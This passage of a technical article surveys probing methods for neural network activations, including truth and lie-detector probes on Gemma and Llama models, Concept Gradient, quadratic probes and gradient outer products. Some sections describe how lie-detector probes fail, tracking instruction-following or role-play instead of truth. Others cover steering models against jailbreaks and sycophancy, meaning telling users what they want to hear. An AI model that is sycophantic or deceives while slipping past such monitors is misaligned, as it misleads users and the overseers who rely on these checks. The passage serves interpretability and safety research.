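To find out what such probes were detecting, the researchers built datasets in which the true answer was wrong by some other standard. In one, the instructions required square brackets, but the correct sum appeared in round brackets and an incorrect sum in square ones. All but one of the earlier probes ranked the incorrect answers higher, with AUCs below 0.4. The exception was a probe that gave inverted results in two of the other four tests. The others had apparently learned to detect whether an answer followed the instructions.

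Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe on true and false statements, their negations, and questions the model was instructed to answer incorrectly. It scored 1.00 on the bracket test and 0.98 on the characters. So a direction that separated true from false existed under the characters, but the older probes had not found it. On Gemma 3 27B, the model in the conversation experiments, the new probe's AUC with the characters never fell below 0.90.

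The tests used a single question and answer, so the same explanation may not hold for long conversations. The list of things a probe might follow is incomplete. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the bracket test and two similar tests, but had an AUC of 0.17 with the characters.

Sturgeon and colleagues found that role-play does not always change a truth probe's scores much. They gave Llama 3.3 70B the identities of historical figures such as Darwin, and compared false statements that people of the time believed with false statements that they would have rejected. Prompting the model to play the figure raised the scores of the believed statements relative to the rejected ones, but not into the range of true statements. Sturgeon and colleagues probed statements in the user's message, whereas Lampinen and colleagues probed answers in the model's own. However, Sturgeon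 and colleagues report that moving the statements into the model's message made little difference. A short description of a character may influence the model less than a long conversation in which it has already committed to a position.

One way to separate the two explanations would be to fit one probe to factual and non-factual answers from many long conversations and test it on conversations about new topics. High accuracy on the new topics would show that a common direction exists, but low accuracy would not rule one out, because the training data might not have isolated it.

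### Label statistics and the network's own use

Whichever explanation is right, f is an average of labels the researcher assigned, over prompts the researcher chose. The network computes its output without access to the labels or the choice of prompts. In the product example, the weight on a went from 0.8 to −0.8 because the mix of inputs changed. The network's parameters stayed the same, so later layers would have responded to any given pair (a, b) exactly as before. The weight therefore cannot measure that response.

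Finding out how later layers use activations requires intervening on them. Marks and Tegmark found that in larger models, the difference between the average activations for true and false statements generalised about as well as other probe directions. But changing activations along this direction affected the model's output more than changing them along the others.

The effect of an intervention can also depend on context. Lampinen and colleagues fitted a separate direction to the activations just before Gemma answers. Adding this direction in an empty context made the model more likely to answer "yes", but adding it after the chakra conversation made the model more likely to answer "no". After the consciousness conversation, it made "yes" more likely, as in the empty context.

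A reversal like this can occur without any change in the network. If later layers compute the product ab, raising a increases the output when b is positive and decreases it when b is negative. The experiment does not show whether the model uses the factuality directions from the earlier tests, because those came from a different position in the text, after the answer.

### Stating a probe population

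Economists also have to choose a population when they decide whom to survey, but they cannot send the same person through school twice. A researcher with a frozen network can run any prompt as often as needed, record its exact activations, and intervene on them. Researchers can therefore define a probe's population by specifying the model version, layer and token position, the templates and topics, the shares of false and negated statements, and the text that comes before them. These choices determine the best linear probe, which researchers can estimate as closely as they like by running more prompts from the same population.

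Researchers who control the prompts can also separate attributes that usually occur together. They can cross truth with negation, instructions and role so that none of those three predicts the label. The questions that required wrong answers separated truth from obedience in this way.

In the product example, however, an even mix of b = +1 and b = −1 gives a weight of zero on a, even though a matters for every input. Fitting one probe to the inputs with b = +1 and another to those with b = −1 gives weights on a of 1 and −1, which together describe f completely.

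Each of these separate weights describes a narrower population, which generally makes it easier to interpret, though it then applies to fewer inputs. For c = t², a line accounts for 94% of the variance on [0, 1] and 99.7% on [0.4, 0.6]. The weight is 1 on both intervals, but the slope of t² ranges from 0 to 2 on the wider one and only from 0.8 to 1.2 on the narrower one.

For a lie detector, the relevant population is conversations that haven't happened yet, and no choice of templates is guaranteed to match them. The Gemma probe was refitted on a clearly defined population of general questions, asked in an empty context and on opposite day. After the chakra conversation, it kept its meaning for similar questions but not for questions about chakras.

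## Measuring the slopes directly and checking a weight

Fitting separate probes to narrower populations brings each weight closer to a slope of f. A nonlinear probe can estimate the slope at every activation, which is the limit of this process. The researcher fits a flexible function g(h), such as a small neural network, to the concept and differentiates it. Standard software computes ∇g(h) exactly, but ∇g matches the gradient of f only if the fit captures the slopes of f and not just its values.

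### Concept Gradient

Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Gradient*, replaced the linear probe in TCAV, the test of whether a network's output responds to a concept, with a nonlinear one. Let F(h) be the output, for example the network's score for one species of bird. Their measure is

CG(h) = ∇F(h)·∇g(h) / |∇g(h)|².

To raise the concept by a small amount δ, the activation vector has to move by a step s with ∇g·s = δ. Many steps do this, and the shortest is δ∇g/|∇g|². The dot product of that step with ∇F gives the change in the output, which is δ times CG(h). With a single activation, CG(h) is F′/g′, as the chain rule gives.

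If g is linear, the formula reduces to the dot product in TCAV, except that TCAV divides by the length of the weight vector instead of the squared length. Suppose the concepts are c₁ = 100h₁ and c₂ = h₂, and the output is 10h₁ + h₂, which equals 0.1c₁ + c₂. Dividing by the squared length gives the correct importances, 0.1 and 1, while dividing by the length gives 10 and 1, which ranks the concepts in the wrong order.

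Because CG uses the shortest step, it depends on the units of the activations. If the concept is h₁ + h₂ and the output is h₁, CG is 0.5. Recording h₁ in units a tenth the size makes its values ten times larger and lowers CG to about 0.01. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that CG depends on how the network represents its input and leave an invariant version to future work.

The toy problem used to test Concept Gradient has two inputs between −1.65 and 1.65, two concepts, sin(0.54x₁) and sin(0.92x₂), and an output equal to 0.36 times the first concept plus 0.23 times the second. The correct importance of each concept is the derivative of the output with respect to that concept, which is 0.36 for the first and 0.23 for the second at every input. On a network trained to compute the output, linear concept vectors had mean squared errors between 0.035 and 0.066, depending on the layer, and Concept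 Gradient had an error of 0.0036. Curvature may not explain the whole difference, because a score that divides by the length of w does not estimate this derivative even when the concept is linear.

They used photographs of 200 bird species and ranked 112 attributes, such as bill shape and eye colour, by importance. They then measured recall@30, the share of a bird's labelled attributes that appear in the top 30. In the introduction, they report a gain over linear concept vectors of 6% for the best layer and 30% averaged over layers. Their results table shows a wider gap for the best layer, 0.98 against 0.73 in one of the three networks. Recall measures whether a method finds attributes that the bird has, but the network may not use all of them.

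These scores treat each concept separately. When Bai and colleagues estimated all the concepts jointly, measuring the importance of each with the others held fixed, recall@30 fell from 0.98 to 0.31. One of their examples shows why. If the output is h₁ + h₂ and the concepts are c₁ = h₁ and c₂ = h₁ + 0.1h₂, the output equals −9c₁ + 10c₂. The −9 is the correct slope with c₂ fixed, even though the output rises with c₁ when c₂ is not held fixed. Holding correlated quantities fixed is still difficult with a nonlinear probe.

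### Quadratic probes

A quadratic probe adds squares and products of activations to the weighted sum:

q(h) = hᵀWh + w·h + b,

where W is a symmetric matrix. Its gradient is 2Wh + w, which changes with the activation. For the concept h₁h₂, the gradient is (h₂, h₁), exactly the slopes that a linear probe averages away.

*WAQS* (Zhu and Khalili, 2026) shows when this form is correct. If the "yes" and "no" activations are both normally distributed, with covariance matrices Σ₊ and Σ₋, the log-odds are exactly quadratic, with W = −½(Σ₊⁻¹ − Σ₋⁻¹). When the covariance matrices are equal, W is zero and a linear probe is enough. Suppose instead that there is a single activation h, both classes have mean zero, and the variance is 1 for "yes" and 4 for "no". This resembles the classifier that stored "country" close to the middle of an axis. The gradient of the log-odds is then −0.75h, which points towards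 zero from both sides, but a linear probe gets a weight of zero.

Zhu and Khalili used the gradient to steer language models, adding a multiple of 2Wh + w to each activation. They also tried a frozen version, which adds the average of the gradients over the training inputs to every activation. The results below are for Llama-2-7B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, with GPT-4o as the judge:

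| Vector added | True answers | True share × informative share |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic probe, gradient at each activation | 41.6% | 20.4% |
| Quadratic probe, average gradient | 38.6% | 13.5% |
| Linear probe weights | 38.1% | 13.3% |
| Difference of class means | 39.5% | 18.8% |

Averaging the gradient brought the quadratic probe down to the level of the linear probe. This is unsurprising, because on normally distributed activations a linear probe's weights are already proportional to an average gradient. (The experiment compared the effects of the vectors, not their directions.)

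Zhu and Khalili attribute the advantage of the full gradient, 2Wh + w, to its direction adapting to the input, but its length adapts too. Freezing the gradient removes both adaptations, so comparing the full and frozen gradients cannot separate their effects. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, kept the direction fixed and trained only the strength to depend on the activation. With logistic probe directions, this raised average success over 11 tasks in Llama-3.1-8B from 74% to 82%.

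The quadratic probes were not clearly better at detection. On harmful and harmless prompts, a linear probe classified 92.9% correctly, and quadratic probes with W restricted to rank 1, 2 or 4 classified 88.9%, 91.7% and 94.7%. The linear probe had the highest AUC. In tests of whether steering made Llama-2-7B resist three jailbreak attacks, the two kinds of probe differed most on one attack, which succeeded 1% of the time with one kind and 5% with the other. Changing the rank of the quadratic probe moved that rate between 0.5% and 5%, so the difference is weak evidence that either kind is better. The difference was clearer for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, which steering with quadratic probes suppressed about twice as strongly as steering with linear ones.

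### Averaging outer products instead of gradients

Slopes of opposite sign cancel in an average gradient. They do not cancel in the average gradient outer product,

M = E[∇f(h)∇f(h)ᵀ],

a matrix whose entry in row j and column k is the average of slope j times slope k. Its diagonal holds the average squared slopes. For f = h₁h₂ with independent standard normal activations, the average gradient is (0, 0). The diagonal entries of M are E[h₂²] and E[h₁²], both 1, and the other two are E[h₁h₂] = 0, so M is the identity matrix.

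M equals the outer product of the average gradient with itself plus the covariance matrix of the gradient. The squared length of the average gradient, divided by the average squared length of the gradient, therefore measures how well one vector can represent all the slopes. This ratio is 1 if the gradient is constant. For c = h₁², it is 0 when h₁ is standard normal and 0.9 when h₁ has mean 3 and standard deviation 1. With several activations, the ratio depends on their units, so a researcher should standardise them first.

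If the concept depends on a single weighted sum v·h, the top eigenvector of M lies along v, even for (v·h)², where the probe weights can vanish. This requires correct gradients but no assumption about the distribution of activations. If the concept depends on two weighted sums, M generally recovers the plane they span. M does not show how the concept varies within that plane, since (h₁² + h₂²)/2 also gives the identity matrix.

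M also does not determine the sign of v, because v and −v have the same outer product. Hsu and colleagues choose the sign afterwards from the correlation with the labels. For a concept such as h₁², with h₁ symmetric around zero, that correlation is zero and neither sign is right.

*Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (2026) traces the matrix M to statistical work by Härdle and Stoker in 1989 and by Hristache and colleagues in 2001. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) applied it to language models through the recursive feature machine algorithm. The algorithm first fits a kernel regression, which predicts a label from the labels of similar activation vectors, and computes M from the gradients of that fit at the training examples. It then refits the regression with √((h − h′)ᵀM(h − h′)) as the distance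 between two activation vectors, so that differences count most in the directions where the prediction changes most. It repeats this cycle of computing M and refitting.

The gains in detection were uneven. These are accuracies for detecting hallucinations, or prompts likely to cause them, from the best single layer of Llama-3.1-8B:

| Test | Recursive feature machine | Linear regression | Logistic regression |
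|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 91.6% | 92.0% | 92.8% |
| HaluEval, general prompts | 82.0% | 78.6% | 71.0% |
| FAVA | 63.9% | 62.6% | 57.8% |
| HaluEval-Wild | 70.2% | 68.6% | 67.9% |

The gain is clear only for the general prompts, since the margins of error on the last two tests are three to six points. For toxic prompts, linear regression beat the recursive feature machine in all three models at the best single layer. Combining layers raised scores on most tests for linear probes too.

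Beaglehole and colleagues steer a model by adding the top eigenvector to its activations. This worked best of five methods for turning Python programs into JavaScript, but all five did about equally well at switching between human languages. Hsu and colleagues later compared three kinds of direction. At a fixed steering strength, the eigenvectors were not the best in any of four models. When the strength could vary with the activation, they were best or tied for best in all four.

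The choice of training activations mattered more than any of this. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B towards 512 concepts, including fears, moods and personas. Changing only the tokens that supplied the activations raised the success rate from 49% to 78%. For fears, switching from one token near the end of the prompt to another raised it from about 10% to 75%.

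An eigenvector of M is also a combination of gradients, so adding it to an activation mixes two kinds of vector. Dual steering avoids this mismatch. Beaglehole and colleagues note that the best direction for detecting a concept can differ from the best direction for steering it, even when both tasks are linear. They consider it an open question why one direction so often works for both.

### Comparing a linear probe with a nonlinear one

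A researcher with a linear probe can start by training a nonlinear probe on the same activations and comparing the two on held-out data. The gap is often small. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), a truth probe with one hidden layer had an AUC only 0.037 higher on average than a linear one. The two probes' confidence intervals overlapped in 15 of 16 combinations of model and writing style. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) reports higher accuracy from nonlinear probes but the same conclusions about which models and layers encode direction.

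A large gap shows that the linear probe doesn't fully capture f. Even when the gap is small, so that the linear function's values are close to f's, its slopes can still be wrong, as in the example with u and u³.

The next step is therefore to compare the linear probe's weights with the nonlinear probe's average gradient over the same held-out inputs. For a logistic probe, this should be the gradient of the predicted probability, because that is the gradient related to w in the theory for normal activations. The correlation between the weighted sums of activations given by the two vectors is a better measure of agreement than the cosine between the vectors, because it doesn't depend on the coordinates. Some disagreement in size is harmless. For the cubic concept on a uniform activation, the weight was 0.6 and the average slope was 1, and both are correct averages of the slope.

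*Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) uses linear and nonlinear probes to find directions for personas in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then compares the effects of strengthening or weakening those directions. The effects were similar, except that the nonlinear probe was about 50% better at amplifying a persona that answers in Chinese.

Gradients are unreliable where there are no data. In that example, where c = u⁵, the three functions that fit the concept perfectly, h₁⁵, h₁²h₂ and h₂^(5/3), have average gradients of (1, 0), (0.4, 0.33) and (0, 0.56). A nonlinear probe would return one of many possible gradients, depending on its architecture and training. Fitting two different kinds of nonlinear probe can expose the problem. If they predict equally well on held-out data but have different gradients, the data do not determine the slopes.

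### Testing for a linearity gap

A researcher can also estimate the linearity gap without a nonlinear probe for the concept. To do this, they predict h_j from the other activations twice, once with a linear model and once with a flexible model, and compare the errors on held-out inputs. The flexible model's error variance estimates V, the variance in h_j that the other activations can't predict. Subtracting it from the linear model's error variance gives an estimate of Var(Δ).

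In the earlier example with h₁ = x² plus noise and h₂ = x, the linear model leaves an error variance of 3, and a flexible model that fits the parabola reduces this to 1. The gap between the two models' predictions therefore accounts for two thirds of the variation in h₁ that the probe uses.

To remove the gap, Kunievsky recommends adding the flexible prediction of h_j to the regression as a control. The average of h_j given the other activations and this prediction is the prediction itself, which is trivially a linear function of the controls. The gap is then zero, and the weight on h_j equals its average slope. Here is the result for all four concepts from the earlier example:

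| Concept | Weight on h₁ | Weight on h₁ with x² as a control | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| h₁ − h₂² | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| h₁ − 3h₂² | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| h₂² | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |

The control has to be accurate. If the estimate of x² contains independent error with variance 0.1, the weight in the last row is 0.09 instead of 0, and with variance 1 it is 0.40. The model also must not overfit, because one that memorised its training data would return h₁ itself and leave nothing to estimate. Fitting the model on half of the inputs and predicting the other half avoids this.

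The control corrects one weight at a time, so correcting every weight in a layer with 4,096 activations would take 4,096 flexible models. But most researchers interpret only a few weights, and the models can be trained without concept labels on any text from the probe population. Kunievsky also suggests plotting the average of h_j against each of the other variables. These plots are easy to make but can miss interactions. If h₁ is the product of two independent standard normal activations plus noise, every plot is flat, even though the two activations together predict h₁.

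Kunievsky defends using regression even when a researcher can estimate this average flexibly, because regression is more efficient and more stable than estimating the whole relation flexibly, especially with many variables. The check can also fail to produce a usable weight. If V is close to zero, as on the curve (u, u³), adding the control leaves h_j with almost no variation of its own, and the weight becomes undefined or extremely noisy.

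### Changing the prompts and the activations

Refitting the probe on different mixes of prompts tests whether its weights depend on the population. This takes little compute, because the researcher can record the activations once and resample them. Zhu and Khalili report about 0.75 seconds to train one linear probe on 4,096 activations, and about twice that for a quadratic probe of rank 1. The mixes should vary attributes other than the concept, such as the share of negated sentences or the writing style. Varying only the share of "yes" examples is a weak test, since a correctly specified logistic probe keeps its weights when that share changes.

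If the weights change by more than sampling noise, they depend on the mix as well as the layer. If they don't, the result shows only that they are stable across the attributes the researcher varied. An even mix can hide an effect, as in the product example, so it helps to fit each subgroup separately too.

None of these checks shows whether the network uses the activation. Testing that requires changing h_j, or moving the activation vector along a direction, and measuring the output. The comparison should include random directions. In experiments by Hsu and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, adding a random direction at a fixed strength succeeded in 25% of cases, against 74% for the eigenvector of M. When they trained the strength to vary with the activation, the random direction reached 63% and the eigenvector 84%. Random directions were competitive on six of the 11 tasks. A flexible intervention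 can therefore succeed with a direction unrelated to the concept.

### What a flexible probe computes for itself

A flexible probe has a similar weakness: if it is powerful enough, it can compute the concept from information that the network has not yet processed. *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) shows this in PatchTST, a network that forecasts time series. PatchTST's first step is a linear map that turns each stretch of 16 values into a longer list of numbers without losing information. Nonlinear probes for properties such as volatility performed best right after this step, before the network had done any nonlinear processing. Linear probes improved only after later layers. The linear result is the relevant one for this network because its forecast is a weighted sum of the final activations.

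OthelloGPT is another example. Early work trained probes on its activations to predict whether each square held a black or a white piece, and only nonlinear probes worked. Neel Nanda then found that linear probes work if the labels are "current player's piece" and "opponent's piece". Let a be +1 if the piece belongs to the player about to move and −1 otherwise, and let b be +1 if black is about to move and −1 otherwise. The label "black" is then the product ab. If the layer encodes a and b separately, a nonlinear probe can multiply them, so its success does not show that the network represents "black".

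In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a way to measure this ability. In what they call a control task, they give each word a random label, the same wherever the word occurs, and train the probe to predict it. The network cannot have learned these labels, so high accuracy reflects the probe's capacity to memorise. The more a probe's accuracy on the real task exceeds its accuracy on the control task, the more the real result reflects the activations. The method works only for items that recur in both training and test data, as words do. If whole sentences that appear only once were given random labels, any probe would score at chance on held-out data.

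Other baselines can serve the same purpose, such as training the same probe on a copy of the network with random parameters or on the words alone. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) uses the words alone in a study of CLIP, a model that matches images to captions. In an early layer, a nonlinear probe scored about 0.21 on a measure of spatial information, more than a linear probe did. But the same kind of nonlinear probe scored 0.22 on a bare list of the words in the caption, so its advantage in that layer need not reflect any processing by the model. On the word list, a linear probe scored higher than the nonlinear one, at 0.36.

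Even simple probes need baselines. Hsu and colleagues projected activations onto a single random direction and fitted a linear classifier to the result. At the best layer for each task, the classifier detected the concept with an average accuracy of 87% to 95%, depending on the model, compared with 98% to 99% for directions from the recursive feature machine.

Several papers from 2026 defend linear probes. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* argues that a nonlinear probe may solve the task itself, which makes its accuracy weaker evidence about the representation than a linear probe's. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* offers a theory of why linear probes can read so much from these networks, based on the networks' architecture.

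The defence is strongest when the question is what a network has made available to a linear readout. It gives less reason to trust the weights as slopes, because a linear probe estimates slopes badly whenever both nonlinearities are present and correlated. Networks can also use nonlinear codes, such as the one that places "country" in the middle of an axis, because most layers apply a nonlinear function to their weighted sums.
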